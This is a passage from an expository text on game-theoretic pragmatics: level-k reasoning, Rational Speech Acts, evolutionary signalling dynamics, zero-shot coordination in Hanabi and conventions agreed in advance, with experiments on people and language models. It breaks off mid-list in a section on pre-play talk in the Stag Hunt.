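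A model that predicts the speaker better doesn't necessarily improve the listener's inferences. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted people's routes much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They use a constructed example to explain how this can happen. Suppose that in nine past exchanges a speaker sent message *a* twice and *b* once in state 1, and *b* twice and *c* four times in state 2. One model of the speaker reproduces these frequencies exactly, while another swaps the frequencies of *b* and *c* in state 2. The first makes the observed messages four times as probable. But if the listener thinks the states are equally likely and hears *b*, the first model gives odds of 1 to 1, and the second gives 2 to 1 in favour of state 2, which matches the record. State 2 is more common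 than the listener supposes, and the second model's error happens to compensate. Anyone choosing a level should therefore test how often the listener understands, as well as how well the model predicts the speaker's messages.

The common payoff is a reason to assume a sophisticated partner, because a speaker who gains when the listener understands has a reason to choose informative messages. The participants who knew that someone would learn from them did change their behaviour. The pair in which both players reason further always has the highest payoff in the ranking, so a designer who settles for L1 gives up that gain permanently. People also adapt to what they think a listener can infer, and a listener who ignores helpful choices gives speakers no reason to keep making them. Milli and Dragan start from the same premise but suggest designing simple robots that people find easy to teach.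 The better choice depends on how reliably the partner teaches, and in their data that reliability was well below 100%, even among people with money at stake.

### Listeners who adjust to the speaker

People use different levels for different partners. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, gave listeners identical messages, which some believed came from an adult and others from a four-year-old at a local kindergarten. In a typical trial, the listener saw a picture message meaning "red" along with a red square, a red triangle and a third object that wasn't red. As on Degen and Franke's simple trials, "red" points to the square, because the speaker could have sent "triangle" but had no message for "square". Listeners divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely each was to be the one the speaker meant.

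| Average points for the intended object | Adult speaker | Child speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (79 people) | 70.8 | 57.3 |
| Experiment 2 (160 people) | 70.7 | 62.2 |

A purely literal interpretation gives 50. In the first experiment, the cover story had the children sending messages to an alien, which may have lowered the figure for the child. The second experiment used a photograph of a child, and its smaller effect is probably more accurate. Both groups gave nearly all their points to the right object when the message fitted only one, so they trusted a four-year-old to match a colour or a shape.

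Mayn and colleagues model the listener as uncertain about the speaker's level. With probability λ the speaker is an S1 who always picks the best message, and otherwise she is S0, who picks any true one. A speaker who means the square has to send "red". One who means the triangle sends "red" only if she is literal, and then half the time. The listener's probability for the square is therefore

1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2) = 2 / (3 − λ).

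This probability is ⅔ if the listener is sure the speaker is literal, ⅘ if λ is ½, and 1 if the listener is sure the speaker always chooses well.

The averages for the child speaker are below ⅔, so no value of λ can produce them. Many participants in both groups gave the two red objects about 50 points each, and about 40% or more in the second experiment said they had guessed. Mayn and colleagues regard most of these people as literal listeners, and they suspect that thinking about a child makes people less inclined to reason about the speaker. The model fits those who did reason. In the second experiment, participants who explained the inference correctly gave an average of 85 for an adult and 76 for a child, which correspond to λ of about 0.65 and 0.37. Fewer people drew the inference from a child's message, and those who did were less confident in it.

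Some participants described their doubts, and one was "in two minds if a 4-year-old would be smart enough". Several seem to have turned such doubts directly into points, for example by giving the triangle 25 points because they saw a 25% chance that the child had only thought about colour. That is too many, because even a literal child who meant the triangle would have sent "triangle" half the time. With λ at 0.75, the formula gives the triangle 11 points.

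In another version of the experiment, the instructions mentioned that the speaker was a child but included neither the alien nor the photograph. The difference was in the same direction but too small to distinguish from zero. People apparently need a vivid idea of their partner before they change how they interpret a message, so a designer can't count on a label such as "beginner" to have that effect.

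### Learning from speakers at different levels

The levels also matter while a listener is still learning the words. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) trained neural networks to pick out one of several pictures of coloured shapes from a message that named its colour, its shape or both. The speakers followed the exact Rational Speech Acts model, knew the language perfectly and were penalised for every word. The networks learned word meanings as literal (L0) or pragmatic (L2) listeners, from a speaker at S1 or S3.

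S3 relies on the listener to infer more, so it uses fewer words. With four other pictures in view, it averaged 1.09 words, against 1.24 for S1. To separate the effect of the reasoning level used in conversation from its effect on learning, Naszádi and colleagues first took a network that had learned literally and changed only how it reasoned afterwards.

| Accuracy of an already trained listener | With S1 | With S3 |
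|---|---|---|
| Interprets as L0 | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Interprets as L2 | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Using L2 instead of L0 as the listener raised the success rate by 0.7 points with S3 and made no real difference with S1. The choice of speaker mattered much more, with S1 outperforming S3 by about 5 points for L0 and 4 for L2. The result differs from Game B, where L2 does better with a deeper speaker, because these listeners had learned the words imperfectly and a second word gave them another chance to identify the picture. The success rates also include no penalty for the extra words, which S3 avoided.

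The networks that learned from S1 were also more accurate. In the final test with an S1 speaker, L0 learners reached 80.7% after learning from S1 and 79.1% after learning from S3, while L2 learners reached 84.8% and 83.2%. Reasoning about the speaker can make up for concise teaching, since L2 networks taught by S3 performed about as well as L0 networks taught by S1. The setting is tiny, with six colours and five shapes, but the result makes sense for any listener who is unsure what the words mean. It gives another reason for Milli and Dragan's preference for the literal side, since being explicit also protects against errors unrelated to levels.

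### Language models as partners

Estimates of how deeply people reason don't carry over to language models, and people can badly misjudge the models' reasoning. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the game of guessing two-thirds of the average in groups of three. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and more of them chose 0, the equilibrium, against the models. Those who chose 0 explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Both models, now long superseded, had chosen 50, the guess of someone who doesn't reason at all. As in Game B, overestimating the other players did no harm, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who guess 50.

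More recent models can follow a long chain of reasoning when told how long it should be. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) built games in which nearly every depth of reasoning up to 10 leads to a different move. In one game, a player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and earns a large bonus for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent, so level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66 and so on. When the instructions described the opponent's level, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short at levels above 4. The models computed each best response correctly, and their errors came from taking too many or too few steps.

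The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from thirty of its past moves. Accuracy stayed above 80% in the game just described but fell to 55–66% in another, 10–18% in a third and under 3% in the last. These games were competitive, and a cooperative partner's level might be easier to infer. Still, the drop suggests that telling a model what level to expect is safer than leaving the model to infer it.

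Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, offer one explanation for such failures, concluding that their agents mostly extended trends instead of reasoning about one another. Fifty GPT-5 agents decided repeatedly whether to join a project whose value rose with the number who joined. The equilibrium depends only on the current price, not on past rounds. When prices rose steadily and the agents strongly affected one another, seeing three past rounds cut the group's distance from equilibrium from 11.1 participants to 5.6. When prices jumped back and forth over a narrowing range, history improved it only from 18.7 to 14.2, no better than the 14.0 of agents who had seen each price in isolation. Another sequence fits this explanation less well. It also had no steady trend, but the agents affected one another less, and history cut the distance from 17.2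 to 3.3. Using the past is also reasonable when the other players don't follow the equilibrium. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, likewise found that small, older models kept a fixed level across rounds, though that is weak evidence about current ones.

A mismatch in reasoning levels can ruin coordination when the players must choose different actions. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents built on a Llama model choose between A and B simultaneously, 15 times, with each agent earning 5 points whenever their choices differed. Each agent saw only its partner's previous choice, and the game began as if both had just made the same choice.

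| Points out of 75 | Partner at level 0 | Partner at level 1 | Partner at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Level 1 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Two level-0 agents both switch after a failure, so they fail again. Two level-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay. Agents succeed when their levels differ by one. Unlike in Game B, reasoning at a higher level doesn't prevent these failures, because the best response keeps alternating between switching and staying.

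Mu and colleagues built an agent that estimates its partner's level. Before each round it predicts what a partner at level 0, 1 or 2 would do, then responds to the prediction from the level that has been most accurate so far. It earned 70 to 75 points with partners at a fixed level, but two such agents playing each other earned nothing, because each kept adjusting to the other in step. Two agents that instead chose among the predictions at random, weighted by past accuracy, earned 68 on average. Mismatched pairs did much better, at 41 to 66 points, when the agents chose more randomly and had three options, two of which would always differ from the partner's choice. Estimating the partner's level is therefore most valuable when only one response works.

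*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game in which the speaker knows a number from 0 to 100 on a scale such as hot to cold and gives a clue to it. For 70, one person's clue was "early winter", and other people guessed 76 on average. The largest language models guessed almost as accurately as people. Adding a step of Rational Speech Acts reasoning didn't improve their guesses much, but it did help them as speakers. To speak with this step, the model writes 32 possible clues and favours those from which a simulated listener would guess the number. The table shows how far listeners' guesses were from the number, so lower is better. Qwen3 32B wrote all the model clues.

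| Listener | Model's clue | Model's clue, chosen with a simulated listener | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 9.9 |

Thinking about the listener helps in every row, but people still do better with human clues, while the model does better with its own. The simulated listener was a copy of the speaker, so testing clues on it mostly shows how well they work for partners like the speaker. Testing a system only against itself will therefore overstate how well it communicates with people.

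A model that interprets well may not speak well. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in both roles on the same items. One task used questions with a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?", where a good answer points out that there is no king. Many models were better at judging whether an answer was appropriate than at producing one, and a model's correct judgment did little to predict whether it would also answer correctly. A designer should therefore measure a model's level separately as a speaker and as a listener. People's estimated levels also differed between the roles. Developers have since released stronger models, so the specific scores will become outdated sooner than the differences between tasks.

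### A rule for choosing

The player should start with probabilities for the partner's levels, based on what kind of partner it is. If the choice is between assuming a less and a more sophisticated partner, and p is the probability of the more sophisticated one, the player should assume sophistication when

p × (cost of underestimating) > (1 − p) × (cost of overestimating).

Each loss is measured against the best reply to that partner. In the apple-or-pear game, underestimating the speaker loses 1/9 (about 11 points) and overestimating loses 1/18 (about 6 points), so if the speaker must be S0 or S2, L3 is the better choice when S2 is more than one-third likely. In Game B, overestimating loses nothing, so any chance of a sophisticated partner makes the higher level the better choice.

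With more than two kinds of partner, the player weights each one's strategy by its probability and best-responds to the mixture, message by message. Franke and Degen estimated that most human speakers and listeners are at level 1, and with their estimated shares, level 2 is the best choice in Game B for either role. An L2 listener would succeed with those speakers 82% of the time, compared with 74% for L1. An S2 speaker would succeed with those listeners 81% of the time, compared with 74% for S1.

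The rule is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. With the same shares, only S0 and S2 speakers would say "You may take an apple or a pear", and only about one in thirteen of those who say it is at S2. Under the rule, the listener would then conclude that only one of the two fruits is allowed, which is not how English speakers understand the sentence. For familiar sentences, the listener should go by how people use them.

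A listener who can't put even rough probabilities on the partner's level, and who most wants to avoid a bad result, should use L1. If longer messages carry little penalty, a speaker in the same position can do better by saying enough for listeners of every level to understand. If the two will play again, the player can track which level best predicts the partner, as the agents of Mu and colleagues do, with some randomness in case the partner is doing the same. Players who can agree on a code beforehand don't have to choose a level.

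## Letting repeated play settle the equilibrium

Choosing a level of reasoning helps only if signals mean something before the game starts. Lantern signals have no prior meaning, so iterated best response has no starting point. Players can still arrive at a shared code if they play many times and do more of what has worked. Suppose a few listeners happen to take one lantern to mean the land route. Speakers who use it that way then do slightly better than others, so more listeners benefit from interpreting it that way, and the usage becomes a convention.

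### Populations that copy success

The usual model of this process is the replicator dynamic, which comes from evolutionary biology. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, apply it to a large population of speakers and a large population of listeners who meet at random. Each strategy's share of its population grows if the strategy does better than average and shrinks if it does worse:

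dx_i/dt = x_i × (u_i − ū)

dy_j/dt = y_j × (v_j − v̄).

Here x_i is the share of speakers who use strategy i, u_i is that strategy's average payoff against the current mix of listeners, and ū is the average payoff of all speakers. The second line does the same for listeners. The equations can describe both offspring inheriting strategies and people imitating whoever is doing well.

Take two equally likely states and two messages, and suppose that only two opposite codes are in circulation. If x is the share of speakers using one of them and y the share of listeners using it, the equations become

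dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Speakers move towards the code whenever more than half of the listeners use it, and listeners move towards it whenever more than half of the speakers do. If 70% of speakers but only 40% of listeners start with the code, speakers at first move away from it while listeners move towards it. The code eventually wins because x + y is above 1. If the sum were below 1, the other code would win, so the starting shares alone decide the winner. If "some" and "all" began as meaningless noises, the reversed code of Game A would win as often as the intuitive one.

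The full game has four strategies for each player and the same payoffs as Game A. The average payoff never falls, just as it never fell along Franke's chains, so the populations always settle. A population that pools succeeds half the time, but pooling lasts only until a few speakers and listeners with a common code appear. They also succeed half the time with the rest of the population, but always with each other, so their numbers grow. Huttegger and colleagues conclude that almost every starting point leads to a signalling system.

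### Where the process gets stuck

That result depends on the states being equally likely. If one state has probability 0.9, listeners who ignore the message and always guess that state are right 90% of the time. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, considers what happens when newcomers enter such a population. Speakers who start to distinguish the states do as well as the rest, since listeners ignore the messages. Listeners who start to pay attention succeed only half the time, because most of the messages they hear carry no information, and they tend to disappear before they have met enough of the new speakers. Some populations therefore end up pooling, and more do so the further apart the probabilities are. But pooling also loses less against a perfect code as the probabilities move apart. It loses 50 percentage points when the states are equally likely, 10 when one has probability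 0.9, and 1 at 0.99.

With three or more states, the process can get stuck even if the states are equally likely. In the simulations of Huttegger and colleagues, about 4.7% of the starting points with three states led to partial pooling, in which only some of the information gets through. In a typical case, speakers send message 1 in states 1 and 2, and either message 2 or message 3 in state 3. Listeners take messages 2 and 3 to mean state 3, and after message 1 they guess between states 1 and 2. They succeed two-thirds of the time.

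The population uses two messages for one state while two other states share a message. If message 3 were never used, newcomers could improve on this by using it for state 2, since they would lose nothing with the natives and always understand each other. But when the natives use both synonyms, they misunderstand newcomers who give either one a new meaning. If the natives split evenly between the options, a newcomer with a perfect code succeeds with them only half the time, while natives succeed with each other two-thirds of the time. The new code does better only once more than a quarter of the other population has adopted it.

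Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, and Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, proved by different methods that the dynamic can actually settle on a suboptimal signalling system, rather than only appearing to because a simulation moves very slowly. The neural networks of Kang and colleagues developed a similarly flawed code that barely distinguished objects of similar colours.

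How serious this problem is depends on how much noise there is. If 1% of each generation picks a strategy at random, the two-state game still ends with about 98.7% of each population using the same code, and the only other resting point, where all strategies are equally common, is unstable. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reports that when the states are not equally likely, the outcome depends on which side experiments more. If listeners try new strategies at least as often as speakers do, almost every population finds a signalling system. If listeners experiment much less, populations can stay at a point with practically no communication. The three-state game is harder to analyse. Noise leaves at least one resting point near each family of partial pooling equilibria, and that point is unstable. This suggests, but does not quite prove, that noise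 frees populations from these traps.

The same paper describes individuals who learn without copying anyone. The speaker has an urn for each state, filled with balls marked with messages, and the listener has an urn for each message, filled with balls marked with states. The speaker draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the message marked on it. The listener then draws from the urn for that message and acts on the state marked on the ball. After a success, both add another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. Neither player needs to know that there is a partner. With two equally likely states, this process reaches a signalling system with probability one. With more states, it can end with synonyms and shared messages. In a game with five states, for example, one state may have two messages while two others share one, which leaves the players right 80% of the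 time.

### Stable codes, and which of them

Before anyone studied these dynamics closely, theorists had a simpler test. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers with any other strategy would do worse than the natives. This happens if newcomers do worse with natives than natives do with each other. It also happens if both groups do equally well with natives, but natives do better with newcomers than newcomers do with each other.

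Karl Wärneryd showed in 1993 that among pure strategies only signalling systems pass this test in games like Lewis's. Newcomers who depart from a signalling system lose because they and the natives misunderstand each other. A pooling population with an unused message fails the test because newcomers can use that message among themselves at no loss. Andreas Blume, Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel, also in 1993, applied a version of the test to whole sets of strategies and found that stable outcomes in common-interest games must be efficient. They also found that complete silence is not stable under a related condition when interests only partly coincide.

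The criterion improves on those based on payoffs alone by explaining how communication could drive out pooling without anyone planning it. But it treats all n! perfect codes alike. A few newcomers using the reversed code would fail every time with the natives of a population that used the intuitive one, and so would newcomers using the intuitive code in a population that used the reversed one. The criterion also shows only that a population will stay at a perfect code once it is there. Jäger (2008) notes that Wärneryd considered only pure strategies, and the partial pooling that traps some populations depends on a mixture of strategies.

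### Meaning in the laboratory

People can settle on an equilibrium much faster than the models might suggest. Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong, Yong-Gwan Kim and Geoffrey Sprinkle published the best-known experiment in 1998, in *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games*. Their speakers could send only arbitrary symbols, which the experimenters had scrambled so that nobody could rely on a symbol's usual associations or its position on the screen. Players changed partners from round to round. When the players' interests coincided, the symbols came to convey the state reliably within a few dozen rounds at most. This happened sooner when players could see how the whole group had been using the symbols, because listeners could then learn which chance links between symbols and states everybody else was adopting.

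Pairs who already share a language also build codes of their own. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2020), Robert Hawkins, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman had pairs of people describe the same abstract figures to each other over several rounds. Descriptions that began as long phrases shrank to a word or two. Each pair's wording became more stable, while the wording of different pairs diverged. A speaker might begin with "the one like a skater with one leg out behind" and end with "skater", while another pair calls the same figure "bird". The short form works because the partner remembers the long one. Somebody who joins in the last round has only the literal meaning, so they face the ambiguity that the pair has already resolved.

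Groups of language models form conventions too. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had agents meet in random pairs and choose a name from a list. Agents earned a reward when their choices matched, and remembered only their own recent meetings. The groups settled on one name without central coordination. Some names won much more often than others even when individual agents showed no initial preference between them, so the bias came from how agents responded to successes and failures. A committed minority that always used another name could overturn the convention if it was large enough. The models tested are now old, and the size of the bias surely differs in newer ones.

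### Codes that strangers cannot read

The history two players share does not help a third player. The most thorough measurements of this come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players hold cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and must play each colour in order. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of a limited number of tokens on a hint that points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three wrong plays normally scores 0. A hint is always true, and players can give it further meaning. A hint about green, for instance, can also mean that the green card is safe to play now.

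Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained programs in self-play, where a program learns by playing with copies of itself. The programs averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 in cross-play, where programs from separate training runs are paired. One program would hint at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner would take the hint as an instruction to play the second.

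Other-Play removes arbitrary choices. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so during training each player sees them randomly relabelled. A private rule such as "green means discard" stops working, because what one player calls green the other may see as red. Only conventions that work under every relabelling score well. The cross-play score rose to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the programs also had to predict which of their own cards were playable.

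In a smaller example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on an arbitrary one of the nine, so separately trained players match only about one time in nine. Other-Play treats the nine as indistinguishable, which takes that low chance of matching into account, so it picks the lever that pays 0.9.

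Other-Play needs some asymmetry in the game, like the odd lever, to coordinate players. With two equally likely states and two meaningless messages, swapping the messages turns one code into the other, so a player trained by Other-Play could do no better than guess. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it does not rule out private conventions that treat all colours the same way. For example, one of the trained programs used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

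Hu and colleagues also had twenty members of a board game club each play one game with the Other-Play program and one with a strong self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with the self-play program, counting the points they had when they ran out of lives. Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on 3. The test was small, but the difference was large.

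### Starting from a fixed level 0

Level-k reasoning is another way for two strangers to coordinate, because if they start from the same level-0 player and best-respond step by step, they should arrive at the same strategies. In Hanabi, level 0 can play at random because the rules require every hint to be true. Even a random hint about green shows which cards are green, so the rules supply the literal meaning that S0 and L0 got from English.

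"Other-Play" also tried this, without success. Over ten levels, the cross-play score rose and fell and never exceeded 6.87. The lever game shows one reason, which is that a fixed starting point does not help when several first responses are equally good. With a random partner, the nine levers with a reward of 1 are all equally good, so level 1 picks one arbitrarily, level 2 copies it, and another chain will probably have picked a different one.

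Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) got the method to work in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. When they trained five levels one after another, level 5 scored 22.77 with the level-4 player it had trained with but 17.04 with level-4 players from other runs, because it had learned the accidental habits of one partner. Training all the levels at the same time nearly removed the gap (23.47 and 23.16), since each level had to adapt to a partner that kept changing. Their best version adds a player that learns to respond to all the levels, with more weight on the top two.

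Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, found a different weakness in level-k. A level-1 player interprets past hints as random and also expects its partner to keep playing at random, so it never tries anything that needs cooperation. In their toy game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. A right guess gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light that has no set meaning, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or quit for 1 point. Players trained by self-play use the light as a code, but separately trained players may use opposite codes, so when paired they score 10 half the time and −10 the other half. A level-1 Alice quits. Off-belief learning has each player interpret past moves as if a random player had made them, while expecting future moves from a competent partner. Alice then gives up 5 points to show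 Bob the pet, and she scores 5 with any partner trained the same way.

Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has exactly one result for a given level-0 player, so in principle separate runs can't end with different codes. The procedure can also be repeated, with each level interpreting moves as if the level below had made them. In the toy game, though, the higher levels differed between runs because small training errors grew from one level to the next.

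The table lists average two-player Hanabi scores from these papers. In the last column, the partner is a program trained to imitate people's moves on a game website.

| Training method | With its training partner | With a separate run | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Level-k, one level at a time | 17.0 | 17.2 | 13.0 |
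| Level-k, all levels together | 22.3 | 22.1 | 15.9 |
| The same, with the added best response | 23.4 | 23.3 | 16.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.0 or 16.8 |

The two figures in the last row come from different papers, so it's unclear which method does best with the imitation of people. Level 1 of off-belief learning uses no conventions and still scores nearly 21, so a Hanabi team seems able to earn most of its points without a private code.

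The middle column is an imperfect measure of play with strangers because both players come from the same training method. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) paired such programs with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Two copies of the bot score 21.05 together, but level-4 off-belief learning scored 5.19 with it, and another method that reaches 24.43 in cross-play scored 4.41. These programs can coordinate with strangers trained by the same method, but they do much worse with a partner whose conventions developed among human players.

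Chirra and colleagues also asked language models to write a Hanabi-playing program within two hours. The models could test the program only against copies of itself, but they were told that it would have to play with independently written partners. The programs scored about 19 in cross-play, well below the specialised methods. They did much better than those methods with the convention-following bot, scoring up to 14.87 for Claude Fable 5.1, although nobody had told the models which conventions the bot used. The models had probably learned these human conventions from text, since the four of them earned 83% to 89% of the points in a quiz on them.

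Prior knowledge explains less in Overcooked V2, a kitchen game with several layouts, some of which require players to work out a convention during the game. On one such layout, published self-play programs scored 194 with their training partners and −30 with strangers, while the programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the layouts, but its programs also outscored the published methods on every layout when paired with strangers.

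The gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners depended a good deal on the instructions. It widened when Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score with copies of their own program instead, and it was widest for the most capable models.

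## Fixing a convention in advance

Hanabi programs trained separately fail when paired because each training run settles on its own meanings for the hints. If someone gave both programs the same list of meanings before their first game, neither would have to work out what the other's hints meant. Paul Revere and the sexton of the Old North Church did this when they agreed, before the British army moved, what one lantern and two lanterns would mean.

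Suppose the players in Game B agree in advance that "red hat" means the target, "green monster" the competitor and "purple monster" the distractor. The speaker looks up the object, the listener looks up the message, and they succeed every time. Without the agreement, they would have only the literal meanings. Each would need two steps of reasoning to find this code, and with the mix of people that Franke and Degen estimated, they would succeed only 73% of the time. Players with an agreed code always succeed even if every message is false, as when they use "green monster" for the target, "purple monster" for the competitor and "red hat" for the distractor.

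A code agreed in advance works if both players know it, each is confident that the other will use it, the code has a message for every state that comes up, and neither player would gain by departing from it.

### When only one player knows the code

Suppose Kiki uses the reversed code in Game A, with "some" and "all" swapped, and Bubu has never heard of it. If Bubu is a literal listener, he interprets "all" as all and is always wrong. When he hears "some", he guesses and is right half the time. Their success rate is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 25%, half of what he would get by ignoring her. If Bubu is an L1 listener, he interprets "some" as not all and "all" as all, so he is wrong every time.

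| Speaker's code in Game A | Listener who knows the code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "some" for not all, "all" for all | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Two meaningless sounds | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The reversed code | 100% | 25% | 0% |

So the choice between perfect codes matters whenever some listeners may not know the code. In Game B, the truthful code succeeds 67% of the time with an uninformed L0 and 83% with L1, while the false code above never succeeds with either.

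It isn't enough for both players to have learned the code. Suppose Kiki emails Bubu the reversed code and hears nothing back. If he hasn't read the email, he will interpret her signals as L1 does, and only the ordinary code will work. If he has read it and follows it, only the reversed code will work. So she should use the reversed code only if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to follow it. If Bubu has read the email, he has to consider whether she trusts that it arrived. If he replies, she learns that he knows the code, but he can't tell whether she got the reply.

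Lewis includes this requirement in his full definition of a convention, where the conditions of his rough definition must also be common knowledge. This means that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Critics such as Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked this condition. A designer can usually manage with less, just as Kiki only has to be more than 50% confident. Lewis thinks that people rarely have expectations about expectations beyond about the fourth level. Agreeing in person supplies the first few levels at once, because each person sees the other agree and sees that the other has noticed.

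### States the code leaves out

The lantern code had one signal for land and one for sea. If the army had divided and come both ways, the sexton would have had to improvise a signal, and Revere would have had to guess what it meant.

The same problem arises with objects. Suppose two players have agreed on the truthful code for Game B and then face a display with the old competitor (a green monster with a red hat), the old distractor (a purple monster with a scarf) and a new object, a green monster with a scarf. The code assigns no message to the new object. The only message that is true of it is "green monster", which already stands for the old competitor, while "red hat" stands for an object that is no longer in the display.

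Players who start from literal meaning can handle this display easily. "Red hat" is now true of only one object, so S1 uses it for that object and "green monster" for the new one. L1 interprets both messages accordingly. The table gives the success rates, assuming that a player who keeps to the old code uses literal meaning wherever the code doesn't specify what to do.

| New display | Listener keeps to the old code | Listener reasons from literal meaning (L1) |
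|---|---|---|
| Speaker keeps to the old code | 67% | 67% |
| Speaker reasons from literal meaning (S1) | 67% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the speaker says "green monster" for the old competitor, as agreed. The listener reasons that a speaker who meant that object could have said "red hat", and picks the newcomer. This inference is wrong because the speaker is following the code, though it would be a good one about most English speakers.

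Reasoning beyond an agreed code is harmless if it starts from the code, because the best response to a signalling system is to decode it. A listener who takes the code as given therefore has no reason to leave it. Unlike the lantern signals, "green monster" in the new display also has a meaning in English, so the listener could start from that meaning instead.

### Complete and partial codes

A complete code assigns a message to every state, so the listener never has to infer anything. A partial code fixes some of the meaning, and the players work out the rest. Literal meaning is a partial code that English speakers already share. The listener can rule out the purple monster with the scarf from the literal meaning of "red hat", but has to use reasoning to rule out the competitor, which also has a red hat.

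A complete code takes a lot of work to write when the states keep changing. Degen and Franke's pictures combine three kinds of creature with three accessories, which makes nine objects and 84 different displays of three. Four messages can't give each object its own name, so a complete code would need 252 entries to specify which message stands for which object in each display. The literal meanings of the four messages cover all 84 displays, and also apply to any new creature that wears a red hat. But players who rely on literal meanings have to reason, and in displays like Game B most people don't reason far enough.

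A complete code therefore suits a task in which the same few states recur, especially if the players can rehearse it or if mistakes have serious consequences, while a partial code suits one in which new states keep appearing. A designer can also combine them by fixing messages for the recurring states and relying on literal meaning for the rest, but then the players have to agree whether the code or literal meaning takes precedence. In the new display, a rule such as "drop the code whenever an unfamiliar object appears" would have raised the success rate from 67% to 100% for players who can take one step of reasoning.

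Players can also agree on a procedure, such as starting from the literal speaker and iterating to a fixed point. This avoids the mismatch that occurs when one player's chain starts from a speaker, the other's starts from a listener, and the two end at different codes. One sentence is enough to state the procedure, however many displays follow, but both players must be able to carry it out.

### Agreements that a player would break

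When messages cost nothing and both players always get the same payoff, neither can gain by departing from a signalling system, because both already get the maximum. Costs can give a player a reason to depart. In Jäger and Ebert's game, Kiki gets 8 for the long phrase "some but not all" and 9 for a plain "some" that Bubu answers with the safe default. If they agree that she will use the long phrase whenever it is true, she will therefore break the agreement. If they agree instead that "some" means "not all", she gets 10 and has no reason to depart from it.

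A stable agreement isn't necessarily a good one. If Kiki and Bubu agreed on one of the pooling equilibria, neither would have a reason to break the agreement, even though they would fail half the time.

An agreement on an equilibrium needs little enforcement. Lewis points out that two people who arrange to meet don't have to promise anything. Each only has to declare a present intention, even if both reserve the right to change their minds, because each will want to do what the other now expects. A promise adds a separate reason to conform. If that reason is strong enough, the promised action becomes the best one whatever the others do, and Lewis regards this as removing the coordination problem rather than solving it.

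### Talking before a stag hunt

People who share a language can also use it to settle what each will do. Economists have mostly studied this with the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting stag together but hunting hare is safer. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling apply level-k reasoning to players who can send non-binding messages about which action they intend before they choose.

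Unlike S0, their level-0 player has no fact to report. It picks stag or hare at random, honestly announces the choice, and ignores anything the partner says. Higher-level players tell the truth unless another message would serve them better, a tie-breaker much like Franke's. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier Stag Hunt. Both players get 9 if they both hunt stag and 7 if they both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8.

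Without talk, every player from level 1 up hunts hare. If only one player can speak, the reasoning goes as follows:

- A level-1 speaker expects the listener to choose at random, so she hunts hare and says so.
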